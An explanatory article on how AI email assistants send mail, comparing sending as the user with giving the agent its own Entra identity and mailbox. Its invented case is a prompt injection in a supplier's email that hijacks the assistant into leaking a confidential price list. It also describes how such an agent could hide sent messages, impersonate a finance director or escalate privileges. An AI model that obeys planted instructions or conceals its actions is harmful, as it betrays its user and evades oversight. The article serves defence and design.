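# AI agents that send email: the user's identity or the agent's own

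## Who an email says it is from, and how an assistant gets to send one

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending mail or editing a file, as well as producing text. An agent that works for one person is usually called an assistant. Someone has to give an assistant access to a mail system before it can send email, and there are broadly two ways to do this. The assistant can send from its user's address, so that its messages appear to come from the user, or it can have its own account and address. The choice affects which rules an organisation can apply to the agent's mail, how easily an investigator can tell who sent a message, and what an administrator has to switch off when something goes wrong. The most fully documented system for giving agents their own identities is Microsoft Entra Agent ID, an extension of the directory in which Microsoft's business customers keep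 their user accounts.

An invented case helps compare the arrangements. Ana buys components for a manufacturer, and her assistant reads her incoming mail, looks things up in the firm's files and sends replies. One morning a supplier's email arrives with a few lines near the bottom telling the assistant to find the current price list and send it to a given address. The price list is confidential and the address belongs to an outsider. The assistant's language model receives Ana's instructions and the supplier's text together and cannot reliably tell instructions from content, so it may do what the lines ask. In this case, it attaches the price list and sends it. This is called prompt injection, and an agent that follows planted instructions instead of its user's is called a hijacked agent. Nylas, which sells email connections to software developers, warns its customers about prompt injection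 because email agents act partly on the mail they read.

### The addresses on a message

An email can carry three addresses that identify a sender, and most readers look at only one. The envelope address is where reports of failed delivery should go, and the sending mail server gives it to the receiving server before handing over the message. It works like the return address on a paper letter. The receiving side can keep a copy in a header line called Return-Path, which few people read.

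The other two addresses are part of the message itself. *Internet Message Format* (Resnick, 2008), the standard for how messages are laid out, defines the From field as the mailbox of the person or system responsible for writing the message, and the Sender field as the mailbox of whoever transmits it. For example, if a secretary sends a letter for someone else, the secretary's mailbox goes in Sender and the author's in From. When the author and transmitter are the same, the mail program should leave Sender out. Resnick notes that people sometimes misread a missing Sender field as meaning that nobody has specified the transmitter, when it means that the transmitter is the author.

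Suppose the price list goes out with Ana's address in From and no Sender field. Under the standard, this means that Ana both wrote and sent the message, but she did neither. Adding the assistant's address as Sender would correct only the claim about who sent it. A secretary transmits what the boss has written, but an assistant often composes the text as well. It is a matter of interpretation whether Ana is still "responsible for the writing" of a message that she asked for but did not draft, and in the hijacked case she did not ask for it.

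Early mail standards covered programs that send mail. Bernstein, comparing versions of the definition, quotes RFC 822, an ancestor of the present standard, in which the Sender field contains the "authenticated identity" of the person, system or process that sends the message. The draft revision he compares it with mentions only the mailbox of the agent responsible for transmission ("agent" here means anyone or anything that acts). Under another RFC 822 rule, reproduced in Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *SENDER / RESENT-SENDER*, the Sender field of a program-generated message should refer to the human responsible for the program, because "computer programs cannot be held accountable for their behavior". Under that older rule, Ana's address, or that of whoever runs the assistant, would belong in Sender even if the assistant had its own address.

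### What SPF, DKIM and DMARC check

The email format allows a stranger to put Ana's address in the From field. Mail servers use three checks against this kind of forgery, all of which apply to the domain, the part of an address after the @ sign.

With SPF, a domain's owner publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. The receiving server looks up the list for the domain in the envelope address and checks whether the connecting server is on it. With DKIM, the sending side digitally signs parts of the message with a private key, and the receiver verifies the signature against a public key that the domain's owner has published. A valid signature shows that the holder of the key signed the message and that nobody has altered the signed parts since.

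SPF and DKIM can each succeed for a domain unrelated to the one in the From field, and DMARC closes that gap. According to Suped, a vendor of email tools, a message passes DMARC when at least one of the two checks succeeds for a domain that matches the From domain. Under the looser of two settings, a domain matches if it belongs to the same organisation, so mail.firm.example would match firm.example. The strict setting requires exactly the same name. The owner of the From domain can also ask for reports and publish a preference for how receivers should handle messages that fail, but the receiving organisation decides what to do with them. *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Levine and Herr, 2026) is a new edition of the protocol, published in May 2026 by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body behind the internet's main technical standards.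 According to The Rejected Folder's *RFC 9989, 9990, 9991 (May 2026) explained*, it is the first edition with the IETF's formal endorsement, but the basic test is unchanged.

DMARC checks only the domain of an address, not the part before the @. If Ana's firm owns firm.example, then ana@firm.example and assistant@firm.example pass or fail together. The message with the price list should pass, and correctly, because it leaves through the firm's own mail service and comes from the firm's domain. The checks can show that no outsider forged the domain, but not which person or program inside the firm wrote the message.

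### How software gets permission to send

Programs used to log in to mailboxes with the user's password. According to Nylas, Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted mail service, stopped accepting that method in October 2022. Programs now present an access token, a short-lived pass that identifies the caller and lists what the caller may do.

Microsoft's *Authentication and authorization basics* describes how an application gets access to mail and files in Microsoft 365 through an interface called Microsoft Graph. A developer first registers the application with Microsoft's identity platform, which assigns it an application ID. An application that runs on a server also gets a credential, such as a secret string or a certificate, to prove its identity. The application then asks the platform for a token that covers particular permissions. The token, if granted, contains details of the application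 and of any user who has signed in. The application attaches the token to each request it makes to Graph, which checks the token and accepts or refuses the request.

The permission that matters for email is called Mail.Send, and it comes in two forms with very different reach.

Under delegated access, software acts in the account of a signed-in user. The user, or sometimes an administrator, consents to a list of permissions, and the software can then do only what both the list and the user's own rights allow. In Microsoft's example, a user called Tom lets an application read "all" files, and the application can read only the files in the organisation that Tom could already open. For mail, the delegated form of Mail.Send lets an assistant send as the signed-in user. Reading and sending are separate permissions, so if Ana allows her assistant only to read her mail, it cannot email the price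 list through this channel, whatever the supplier's email contains.

An application permission belongs to the software itself, and no user needs to be present. Only an administrator can consent to it, and for Graph that administrator must hold one of two senior roles. The application form of Mail.Send lets a program send mail as any user in the organisation, according to Microsoft's *Send Outlook messages from another user*. Practical 365's *Deprecating Basic Authentication* calls this "extremely powerful (or dangerous)" and points out that Graph ignores the rights that normally decide who may send from whose mailbox. Administrators can use role-based access control in Exchange Online to restrict such an application to the mailboxes it is meant to use, as Microsoft recommends in a reply on its support pages.

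### Who authenticates, and whose address appears

Every message an assistant sends involves two decisions. The first is which identity authenticates, meaning whose name is in the token the software uses to call the mail service. The second is which address appears in the From field. The mail service allows only some combinations, but the first decision does not determine the second.

Human users could send email from other people's addresses long before there were AI agents. In Exchange Online, the Send on Behalf permission lets one user send from another's mailbox. In an example from Microsoft's documentation, Adele Vance sends a message from Pradeep Gupta's address. His address goes in the From field and hers in Sender, and the recipient's mail program shows that she sent it on his behalf. With a second permission, Send As, both fields hold the mailbox owner's address, and the recipient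 has no sign that anyone else was involved. Adele is the person who authenticates in both cases. If she has neither permission, the service rejects the message with an error. The sending program doesn't need to fill in the Sender field, because Graph sets it based on the signed-in user's permissions.

Agents add more identities to choose from. An agent identity is a directory entry that stands for one agent and can hold permissions. It can act for a user through an on-behalf-of flow, in which software exchanges one token for another. For example, Ana signs in to an ordinary application, which passes her token to the agent's service, and the service exchanges it for a new one. Microsoft's *Agent OAuth flows* specifies that the agent's side cannot open a sign-in window and has to receive the user's token from a client application. Microsoft explains that the user is the subject of the new token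 and the agent identity is the actor. When an agent identity works alone, it is the subject.

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, an industry body for sign-in standards, calls for tokens that name both the user and the agent. These would replace impersonation, in which the agent acts as the user and outside services cannot tell the difference. Ordinary delegated access, at least at Microsoft, falls somewhere between the two. Microsoft's tokens contain the application's ID as well as the user's, but the application's ID identifies a registered product, which may serve everybody in the firm, rather than Ana's assistant in particular.

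An agent identity is a service principal, the kind of directory entry that applications have. According to Microsoft's *Entra Agent Users*, a service principal cannot have a mailbox, so an agent identity has to send email through another account's mailbox. Microsoft's solution is to give the agent its own user-type account, here called an agent account, which has no password but can have a mailbox and an address.

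Combining these identities with the available mailboxes gives four arrangements. The table describes the ordinary case, in which nobody has granted extra rights over other people's mailboxes.

| Arrangement | Identity that authenticates | Address in the From field |
|---|---|---|
| An app with delegated access | Ana, through the registered app; the token contains both | Ana's |
| An agent identity acting on behalf of the user | Ana as subject, the agent identity as actor | Ana's |
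| An agent identity with application permission over mailboxes | The agent identity alone | That of the mailbox it uses: Ana's, a colleague's or a shared one |
| An agent account with its own mailbox | The agent account, by way of its agent identity | The agent's own |

Microsoft sorts agents in Agent 365 into three modes instead of four, because its "assisted" mode covers any agent that works with the user's permissions. The first two rows of the table differ only in the token. Their messages should look alike, because Microsoft says Outlook usually sets From and Sender to the same signed-in user. Red Canary, a security company, describes an agent identity sending email for a user in what appears to be a test environment. On 8 May 2026 the agent emailed a chief financial officer with the subject line "Here is your invoice". The mail service's log entry contains one identifier for the agent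 and another for the user.

The third row is the least predictable. Microsoft's example of an autonomous agent has "send-as" permission on a mailbox, and a firm could create a shared mailbox under the assistant's name and confine the agent to it. Recipients would then see much the same as with an agent account. If the administrator instead grants the permission across the organisation, the From field can hold any employee's address. It is less certain that an agent identity can get such broad access than that an ordinary application can, because Microsoft blocks some high-risk Graph permissions for agent identities.

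Only the agent account always has the agent's address in the From field when it sends from its own mailbox. An administrator could presumably let it send from Ana's address by giving it Send As rights over her mailbox, since Microsoft issues it the same type of token that a human user gets. That token is technically "delegated", which is misleading because the agent account takes the place of the signed-in user and no human signs in at any point.

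Some assistants fit none of the four rows because they do not call the mail service's programming interface. They operate a web browser, open the user's webmail in a session where the user is already logged in, and click the send button. South treats these assistants as the hard case for the whole approach because they bypass the controls that depend on tokens and permissions, and their actions are nearly impossible to tell from the user's. If Ana's assistant works this way, the mail service authenticates only Ana, and the price list leaves her mailbox just as if she had sent it by hand.

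## Sending as the user: what recipients, mail servers and the user can tell

The mail assistants from Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all work inside the user's account, so the messages they send leave the user's mailbox under the user's name. How well anyone can tell these messages from ones the user typed depends on who is looking and on the route the messages take.

### From consent to delivery

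Ana first connects her assistant to her mailbox. She signs in, and a consent screen lists the access the software requests. The wording may confuse her because Google describes the send-only Gmail permission as "Send email on your behalf", which here means only that the software can send from her account. Unlike Exchange's Send on Behalf permission, Google's adds no notice for the recipient.

In a company, an administrator may have to agree as well. OpenAI's *Outlook Email and Calendar apps in ChatGPT* describes two separate approvals. An administrator of the firm's Microsoft directory grants the permissions, and an administrator of its ChatGPT workspace then enables individual actions, such as sending. The app requests Mail.Send and offline_access, among other permissions. With offline_access, an assistant can renew its access without a new sign-in, so it can keep working while Ana is away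 from her desk.

The assistant's software now has its token. To send the price list through Microsoft Graph, it makes one sendMail call containing the recipient's address, a subject, some text and the file. If it leaves out the From address, the message takes the address of Ana's mailbox.

According to Microsoft, Outlook then creates a message in Ana's Drafts folder, copies the text, recipient and attachment into it, and returns a code to the assistant to show that the service has accepted the request. The assistant's part ends there. Exchange Online then notifies its transport service, which copies the message out of the mailbox, converts it to the standard internet format if necessary, and moves the original from Drafts to Sent Items. Next, the transport service checks the recipients' addresses and applies any policies that the firm's administrators have set. These policies can reject a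 message because of its content, so this is the firm's last chance to stop the price list. If no policy blocks the message, the service passes it on towards the outsider's mail server, adding the domain's DKIM signature if the firm has set up signing.

Gmail works similarly. According to Google's *Create and send email messages*, the software writes the complete message, including the From field, encodes it as a text string and passes it to the messages.send method. In Google's code samples, the software identifies the user as "me", which means the account the token covers. Graph also accepts a complete message, but a program can instead fill in a few fields and leave most of the formatting to Microsoft.

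### What the recipient can see

The outsider who receives the price list sees Ana's name and address in the From field and no sign that anyone or anything else took part, and any reply goes to Ana. Nylas tells its customers that recipients of mail sent this way see a normal Outlook email from the connected user, "not from a third-party platform".

OpenAI allows ChatGPT to send plain-text mail from a shared mailbox, or on behalf of one, if the user has the necessary rights. If Ana has Send on Behalf rights for a mailbox she shares with colleagues in the purchasing department, the recipient would see that she sent the message for the department. The notice would name Ana even if ChatGPT wrote the message, and would not mention ChatGPT.

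Mail programs usually hide most of a message's headers but let the reader open them. The full headers normally contain time stamps, the servers that handled the message and the results of the domain checks. The price list's headers would show that it came through Microsoft's or Google's mail service, as would the headers of any message Ana types in Outlook or Gmail.

A developer can choose to add headers that reveal more about the program sending the message. In one Microsoft example, a program adds its own headers, with names beginning "x-", to a message it sends through Graph. A program that supplies a finished message can also include a header containing its own name. Microsoft explains that the transport service copies such content "more or less intact", so the header would probably reach the recipient. Software that sends through Gmail writes its own headers anyway.

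It is mostly unknown which assistants identify themselves in the emails they send. Microsoft's Power Platform, a set of tools for building automations, does add identifying headers. Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*, which covers Claude's access to Gmail, mentions no identifying header or "sent with Claude" footer. OpenAI's instructions for ChatGPT's Outlook app don't mention any equivalent, and neither does Microsoft's *Application card* for Copilot Cowork, an agent that carries out tasks across Microsoft 365. But help pages rarely discuss headers, so this is only weak evidence that there are none. A reporter at Tom's Guide wondered whether a watermark in Claude's text, meaning a hidden mark that software could detect, would carry over into Gmail replies.

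A firm can fairly easily check whether email sent by its own assistant is distinguishable from email a user writes. Someone asks the assistant to send a message to an outside account, sends a second message there by hand, and compares the full headers and last lines of the two. The result may change, since a vendor can add or remove a header in any update.

A supplier who has corresponded with Ana for years might notice a change of tone in a message, but the change would not show who or what sent it. Many people now have an AI system draft messages that they check and send themselves.

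### What the mail servers can check

The message passes the authentication checks on the outsider's mail server. The firm's mail provider sends it from a server on the firm's published SPF list, with an envelope address in the firm's domain. The provider also signs it with a DKIM key for that domain, and the assistant never handles the key. The SPF and DKIM domains should both match the From domain, so the message passes DMARC. These checks don't depend on how the message got into Ana's Drafts folder. If the firm's published records contain a mistake, mail that Ana types herself will fail in the same way.

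It would be harder to set up the assistant if its vendor sent the message from its own servers with Ana's address in the From field. Those servers would not be on the firm's SPF list, and the vendor would have no key to sign for the firm's domain, so the message would fail DMARC until the firm changed its published records to admit the vendor. Sending through the user's mailbox avoids that work, which is probably one reason vendors like it.

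The firm's own mail service also receives the application's ID, in the token sent with the sendMail call, and the administrator's logs may record it.

### What Ana can tell

By default, a copy of the message goes to Sent Items, among the messages Ana wrote herself. If she looked there, she could recognise it as the assistant's work because she does not remember writing it or has never heard of the recipient.

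The copy may be missing from Sent Items, because a program using Microsoft's sendMail call can set the saveToSentItems option to false. Microsoft lets administrators force a mailbox to keep copies of what other people send from it, whatever the program requests. That setting covers messages from a delegate, such as a colleague with Send As rights, but Ana's assistant sends as Ana herself, so it does not appear to help her. Google's instructions for sending through Gmail describe no option to skip the copy, and its *Gmail API overview* explains that when software sends a draft, Gmail deletes the draft and creates a message labelled as sent.

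The supplier's planted lines could make the assistant use the saveToSentItems option to hide the price list only if the language model has a way to set that option. This depends on what the developer has built between the model and the mail service. In a typical design, the model fills in a recipient, a subject and a text, and ordinary code makes the call. An assistant that writes and runs its own code against Graph could set any option.

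An assistant that can change the mailbox, rather than only send and read mail, has a second way to hide a message after sending it. ChatGPT's Outlook app requests Mail.ReadWrite, which allows both reading and changing the mailbox. Google's gmail.modify permission rules out only immediate, permanent deletion, so software with it can still move a sent message to the trash.

Other traces may reach Ana without her looking for them. Any reply goes to her Inbox, as does the non-delivery report if the outsider's address is wrong. An attacker would presumably use a working address and not write back. According to Microsoft, Copilot Cowork also shows each action it takes in its conversation with the user, so Ana could find the message there even if it were missing from her mailbox.

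### How current assistants send

Ana's best opportunity to notice the price list comes before it leaves, and here the products differ considerably.

Some agents only prepare a message for the user to send. Google's *Collaborate with Gemini in Gmail* lists drafting and suggesting replies among the Gemini side panel's functions, but not sending. In Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, the user asks for an email, edits the draft in the chat window and selects Send, according to a Microsoft support page that limits the feature to members of Frontier, the company's early-access programme. A notice that Microsoft updated in July 2026 describes a wider release from early May, on by default for licensed users on desktop computers. On phones, users open the draft in Outlook to send it. Digital Trends reported in June 2026 that ChatGPT offers a similar function for emails drafted in its chat window.

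Other assistants, such as Copilot Cowork, make the send call themselves, usually after the user has approved it. Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork now available in Frontier* (2026), a March notice to administrators, listed sending email among the actions that need explicit approval. The user sees a preview of the message and can approve it, cancel it or choose "Don't ask again". Microsoft limits that last choice to one type of action within one conversation. But if Ana approves a harmless reply in the morning and chooses not to be asked again, a hijacked assistant could still send the price list later in the same conversation without a prompt. Microsoft's *Application card* mentions tests of whether an attacker could manipulate Cowork into sending email to unintended recipients, but gives no results.

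Gemini Spark, Google's agent for longer tasks, can forward emails and reply to existing threads. Google says it designed Spark to ask for confirmation before sending communications (*Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps*). It warns that planted instructions could cause an agent to send a user's emails to an outside service without the user knowing, and that its safeguards do not guarantee protection. Spark can also work through the user's Chrome browser, with access to every site where the user is signed in.

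Claude can send, reply to and forward messages through Gmail. By default, it asks for approval before each of these actions, and on the Team and Enterprise plans the account's owners decide whether members can turn this off. 9to5Google's *Claude can now send emails in Gmail, even without your approval* notes that the user still has to ask for a reply, but Claude may then send it without the user seeing the text.

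ChatGPT's settings for connected mail apps range from "Always ask", the strictest, to "Allow all actions", the loosest, which is available only for eligible apps or accounts. OpenAI warns that the loosest setting carries elevated risk because actions may run without another confirmation. In TechRadar's *I sent an email without opening Gmail thanks to ChatGPT's new feature*, the reporter followed the ordinary process, opening the details of the planned message and clicking Allow. The email arrived within seconds, but ChatGPT could not attach a file. That limit would keep the price list from going out as an attachment, but a hijacked assistant could still copy the prices into the body of the message.

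An approval prompt protects Ana only if she is there to read it, and vendors are adding ways for assistants to work unattended. Copilot Cowork and Gemini Spark can both run tasks on a schedule. Eligible ChatGPT users can create tasks that start when a Gmail message arrives, and can limit them by sender or subject. If Ana set up such a task for mail from her suppliers and also allowed ChatGPT to send without confirmation, a supplier's email could both start the assistant and give it instructions. It is unclear whether OpenAI permits that combination.

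Which company enforces the limit also matters. Notebookcheck reports that OpenAI lists gmail.modify as ChatGPT's Gmail permission, and Google defines this permission as covering reading, composing and sending. A user who grants it and tells ChatGPT always to ask before sending is relying on OpenAI's software to enforce that instruction, because Gmail would accept a message sent without asking. Gmail would refuse the message if the user had granted only Google's read-only permission.

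### The case for sending as the user

Sending from the user's address keeps conversations together, but this is a weaker argument for the design than it seems. According to Google, a reply joins an existing thread if the subject lines match and two headers that identify the earlier messages, References and In-Reply-To, follow the email standard. Neither condition concerns the From address, so an agent with its own address could also continue a thread between Ana and her supplier if someone had given it the earlier messages. Using Ana's address does let the supplier keep a single correspondent, and replies return to the mailbox where she will look for them.

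The supplier's familiarity with Ana is probably the stronger consideration. Her address may be in the supplier's contacts, and staff are more likely to open and act on her messages than mail from an unfamiliar address. Recipients would give the same trust to messages from a hijacked assistant. In the invented case this makes little difference, because the outsider is expecting the price list. It would matter a great deal if the planted lines told the assistant to send one of Ana's customers new bank details for an invoice. The customer would receive a message from Ana's real address, possibly in an existing thread, and it would pass every domain check.

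Sending as the user is also convenient. All Claude users can connect Anthropic's Google connectors by signing in to Google, although owners of Team and Enterprise accounts must enable them first. Nobody has to create an account or mailbox for the agent or tell correspondents about a new address. Someone with a personal Gmail account may have no administrator who could set up a managed account for an agent.

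If Ana reads and approves a draft, she takes responsibility for it, much like a manager who signs a letter written by a secretary, so her name in the From field seems fair. Microsoft advises firms that deploy Copilot Cowork to make sure users understand that they are responsible for reviewing and approving its actions. The argument is much weaker once Ana has switched off the approval prompts, because her name then goes on messages she has never seen.

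Vendors put most weight on access. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft all state that their assistants can reach only what the user's account can reach. Microsoft presents this as protection against privilege escalation, where software gains rights its user does not have. This limit is a real advantage over an application permission that covers every mailbox in a firm, but it depends on Ana's rights, not the assistant's task. She can open the confidential price list, so her assistant may be able to open it too, even if its only job is to answer questions about delivery dates. Mail.Send does not restrict recipients either, so the same permission covers a reply to the supplier and a message to the outsider.

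## Giving the agent its own identity and mailbox

The firm can give Ana's assistant its own entry in the company directory instead of lending it her rights. In *Riding the AI Wave*, Simons (2025), who works on identity systems at Microsoft, makes the company's case that every agent needs an identity, much as every car leaves the factory with an identification number, so that a firm can track the agent and control its access.

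An agent with its own identity does not necessarily have its own email address, though. Entra Agent ID uses up to four linked directory entries for an agent, and only one of them can have a mailbox. An assistant can therefore have its own identity and still send all its mail from Ana's address.

### What the four entries hold

A blueprint is a template for one type of agent. Ana's firm might have one for purchasing assistants. The blueprint holds the credentials that the agent's software uses to prove its identity to Entra. These can be a secret string, a certificate, or a federated credential, which lets the software rely on proof from another trusted system instead of storing a secret. Microsoft recommends federated credentials for systems in real use. Compass Security, a security company that tested Agent ID for about two weeks in 2026, could not add credentials directly to either of the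 next two entries.

The blueprint principal records that a blueprint is present in a tenant, meaning one organisation's space in Microsoft's cloud. It is separate from the blueprint because the blueprint may belong to another organisation. If a software vendor built the assistant, the blueprint and its credentials can stay in the vendor's tenant, and Ana's firm gets a blueprint principal when its administrator approves the product. The blueprint principal mainly creates and manages agent identities. Compass found that it can always create these identities, even when neither the administrator's portal nor Graph shows that it was granted permission to do so.

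Ana's assistant and a colleague's could each have an agent identity made from the same blueprint. An administrator can grant a permission to one agent identity directly, or approve it once on the blueprint principal for all the agents to inherit, if the blueprint allows that permission to be inherited. Microsoft lets a firm list the inheritable permissions individually, up to 40 for each service, or allow all of them, in which case later grants pass down automatically.

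Inherited permissions are easy to miss because, according to Compass, they do not show up when someone looks at the agent identity. To find out whether Ana's assistant can send mail, an administrator also has to check the blueprint and the blueprint principal.

A firm needs the agent account only if the agent has to use a mailbox or another service that accepts only users.

| Entry | What it holds | Can it have a mailbox? |
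|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | Credentials, and the list of permissions that agents may inherit | No |
| Blueprint principal | Permissions that an administrator has approved for the blueprint's agents | No |
| Agent identity | One agent's own permissions | No |
| Agent account | Licences, group memberships and anything people share with it | Yes, with a suitable licence |

### From the credential to the mail service

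Because the credentials and the permissions are in different entries, the assistant's software needs two steps to get a usable token. It first presents the blueprint's credential to Entra and names the agent identity it will use. Entra returns an exchange token, which is usable only in the next step. The software then presents the exchange token as proof that it is the agent identity and requests access to a particular service, such as Microsoft Graph. Entra returns an access token containing the agent identity's permissions, and the software attaches it to its sendMail call. In Compass's demonstration, the access token lasted just under ten minutes.

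Anyone who obtains the blueprint's credential can follow the same steps for every agent identity made from that blueprint, so one leaked credential could expose all of the firm's purchasing assistants.

Using an agent account adds a third request. After getting the exchange token, the software obtains another token that represents the agent identity. It then sends both tokens and the agent account's name to Entra, which returns the user-type access token described earlier.

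An administrator first has to approve the agent identity to act as the account and list what it may do there. According to Microsoft, the administrator does this once per agent account, and the approval lasts until someone withdraws it or deletes the account. The administrator should approve one named account, because tenant-wide approval would let the agent identity act as every agent account in the firm.

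### Which address each flow puts on a message

Microsoft calls these exchanges flows, and there are three of them.

In the autonomous flow, the agent identity works alone with application permissions. It has no mailbox, so the From field normally holds the address of whichever mailbox the software names in its request. A Microsoft guide to the identities in Agent 365, the company's product for managing agents, confusingly lists sending email from "the agent's mailbox" as a use for an agent acting under its own identity. The phrase presumably refers to the agent account's mailbox, since the guide distinguishes only two flows.

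In the on-behalf-of flow, the message leaves Ana's mailbox with her address in the From field. Microsoft says the agent in this flow performs actions "as if the user is performing them". Suppose Ana's assistant uses this flow for email and has an agent identity, a sponsor (a person responsible for it) and a full set of directory records. If the supplier's planted lines hijack it, the outsider receives the price list from Ana, just as with an ordinary app. The agent identity makes no difference to the recipient, though it may help the firm's investigators, because Microsoft wants logs to show an agent acting on behalf of a user instead of the user alone.

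A firm therefore can't tell what its customers will see just from a vendor's statement that the assistant "has its own Entra identity". The firm has to ask which flow the assistant uses to send email.

In the agent account flow, when the agent sends from its own mailbox, its address appears in the From field. The outsider would receive the price list from, say, purchasing-assistant@firm.example. Replies would go to that mailbox, so somebody at the firm has to read it or have its mail forwarded.

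The agent account would also change how the assistant gets its information. The supplier's email arrived in Ana's mailbox, which the agent account cannot open unless she or an administrator gives it access. She could forward messages to the assistant or copy it in, or the developer could have the assistant read Ana's mail on her behalf and send from its own account. Microsoft advises developers whose agents have such accounts to use them as the main route to files and other resources. Under that approach, the assistant could open the price list only if someone had shared it with the agent account, for example by adding the account to a group. The assistant would then have less access than Ana, unless her colleagues gave the account all of her access for convenience.

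### What an agent account can and cannot do

Microsoft allows at most one agent account for each agent identity. The link is permanent, so an administrator cannot move an account to a different agent, and deleting the agent identity also deletes its account. A blueprint can create agent accounts only if an administrator grants it permission. The narrower of the two available permissions covers only accounts for the blueprint's own agents.

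The account has no password, and it cannot have a passkey or multi-factor authentication (MFA) factors, such as codes sent to a phone. Its only credential is a token from its parent agent identity. Attackers therefore have no password to phish, but rules that require MFA cannot protect the account either, and Microsoft exempts it from them. Firms can still apply conditional access policies, which set the circumstances in which an identity may obtain a token.

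To get a mailbox, the account needs a suitable Microsoft 365 licence, such as E5. Microsoft says the mailbox is usually ready 10 to 15 minutes after an administrator assigns the licence but can take up to 24 hours. The account has its own address and a directory entry that marks it as belonging to an agent. Colleagues can find it in the organisational chart and mention it in Microsoft Teams.

According to Microsoft, the agent's account has rights close to those of a guest in the organisation by default, although it can see more of the directory's users and groups. Administrators can add it to ordinary groups, which gives it those groups' access. They cannot give it the most powerful administrator roles or add it to the special groups that carry such roles.

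Every agent account also counts towards the directory's object limit. Microsoft's default limit is 300,000 objects for a tenant with at least one verified domain, and 50,000 without one. In its notes on a project called Entrabot, Microsoft considers a company with 100,000 employees who each run seven or eight agent sessions at a time. Giving each session its own account would require over 700,000 accounts. Deleted accounts also count towards the limit for about two months. Microsoft rejected the idea of reusing a pool of accounts because permissions and records from one session could carry over to the next user. In the notes, it recommends reserving agent accounts for long-running agents. Ana's assistant would qualify, but an agent started for a single task would not.

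### Permission to send from any mailbox

A firm may prefer to avoid the cost of an extra account by giving the agent identity an application permission instead. Office 365 IT Pros' *Use RBAC for Applications to Control App Use of the Mail.Send Permission* points out that the application form of Mail.Send covers the whole tenant, including the mailboxes of executives and finance staff.

If Ana's assistant had this permission, an attacker could use the planted lines to request something worse than the price list. They could instruct the assistant to email the accounts department from the finance director's real address and request a payment. As with the option to skip the Sent Items copy, this works only if the assistant's code lets the language model choose the setting, in this case the mailbox. Sending also fails if the named user has no Exchange Online mailbox, according to a reply on Microsoft's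 support pages under the title *401 on graph /sendMail API*.

It is not fully clear whether an agent identity can hold this permission. Microsoft's list of the Graph permissions it blocks for agents includes Chat.Read.All, Calendars.Read and User.ReadWrite.All, but the January 2026 and May versions include no mail permissions. This suggests that an administrator can grant Mail.Send. But Microsoft states in a guide to authorisation that "tenant-wide write or control isn't allowed for agents", and sending from every mailbox seems to fit that description.

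The list is probably more reliable than the sentence in the guide, because it identifies the specific permissions that Microsoft refuses, while the sentence is a general principle. Microsoft also says that the set of allowed permissions will change. A firm can check by trying to assign the permission to an agent identity in a test tenant. Until then, it should assume that the assignment will succeed.

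Compass's tests give another reason for that assumption. Compass tried to assign 1,041 permissions, covering 79 services, to agent identities, and Entra blocked only 97 of them, about 9 per cent. Compass's published examples do not include Mail.Send, so the tests are only indirect evidence that Entra allows it.

That percentage is a poor measure of risk, since one powerful permission can matter more than hundreds of minor ones. More worryingly, some allowed permissions have nearly the same effect as blocked ones. For example, Entra blocks Application.ReadWrite.All but allows Application.ReadUpdate.All, which also lets its holder add credentials to other applications. Compass classed six of the allowed Graph application permissions as dangerous. In one demonstration, Compass used an agent identity with one of the six to make a user account a Global Administrator, the most powerful role in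 the tenant, even though Entra does not allow an agent to hold that role itself.

Compass and Microsoft both list Exchange Administrator among the administrator roles that agents can hold. An agent with this role could presumably give itself the right to send from other people's mailboxes, even without the Mail.Send permission in Entra.

These results show powers that an administrator can grant but that a new agent identity does not start with. Compass also warns that the product is changing quickly, so Microsoft may have closed some of the gaps since. Limits on who can approve permissions provide some protection. Under a change that Microsoft's *AI Admin RBAC updates* scheduled for March 2026, AI Administrators can approve many permissions for agents across the tenant, but Graph application permissions still need approval from someone more senior.

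### Restricting an agent to certain mailboxes

Role-based access control (RBAC) for Applications, an Exchange Online feature, can make an application permission much safer. An administrator assigns a mail role to a program and specifies the mailboxes it covers. Microsoft lists the feature as one way to authorise agents that need to work by themselves with one or a few mailboxes. If Ana's firm confined the assistant's agent identity to a shared purchasing mailbox, a hijacked assistant could still send the price list from that mailbox but could not write as the finance director.

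The restriction works only if the administrator also removes any tenant-wide permission granted in Entra, because Exchange adds its own grants to those in Entra and does not reduce them. Hudu's *Implementing Role-Based Access Control (RBAC) for Microsoft Graph Applications*, a help page for customers of a software company, warns that tenant-wide Graph permissions bypass the limits set in Exchange. If the old permission remains, the assistant looks restricted but can still send from any mailbox in the tenant. The Exchange command Test-ServicePrincipalAuthorization reports what a program may do with a given mailbox, so it makes sense to run it on one that the assistant should not be able to use.

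The feature has existed since December 2022, but Office 365 IT Pros reports that many scripts still use Mail.Send without restriction more than three years later, possibly because their developers don't know about it. In 2025 Microsoft extended the feature to programs that send mail through SMTP, an older protocol. According to Microsoft's *SMTP onboarding to App Role Based Access Control* (2025), administrators previously had to set up those programs' permissions mailbox by mailbox.

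An agent account is the safer choice if the administrator is likely to make mistakes, because it can send only from its own mailbox until someone gives it access to others. An agent identity with the application form of Mail.Send can send from every mailbox unless someone restricts it. Compass recommends delegated permissions over application permissions wherever possible. If the firm followed this advice through the on-behalf-of flow, the assistant's messages would carry Ana's address. The agent account's token is also technically delegated, so the firm can follow the advice without sending under her name.

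### What firms can use now

Agent 365 became generally available to commercial customers on 1 May 2026, according to Microsoft. It costs 15 US dollars per user per month on its own and is also included in the Microsoft 365 E7 package. The licence covers a person who manages, sponsors or uses agents. Microsoft was moving Entra Agent ID to general availability at the same time.

The parts that matter most for a separate address were less mature. In May, Agent 365's general release covered agents working on behalf of users and agents operating behind the scenes with their own access. Support for agents that take part in team workflows with their own access, the kind of work for which Microsoft created agent accounts, was still in public preview. Microsoft had moved blueprints to the stable version of Graph, but the interfaces for agent identities and agent accounts were still in beta, so developers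 had to allow for changes.

By 17 November 2026, organisations had registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365, according to Microsoft. Registration puts an agent in the firm's inventory, so this figure doesn't show how many agents have their own mailboxes.

### Microsoft Scout and its address

Product descriptions can leave unclear which address an agent uses, as with Microsoft's Scout. Microsoft introduced Scout at its 2026 Build conference as an always-on agent that works in the background across Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft 365 apps. In its announcement, Microsoft said that each agent has its own Entra identity instead of a shared service account and that Scout acts on the user's behalf, but it did not specify the address on Scout's mail.

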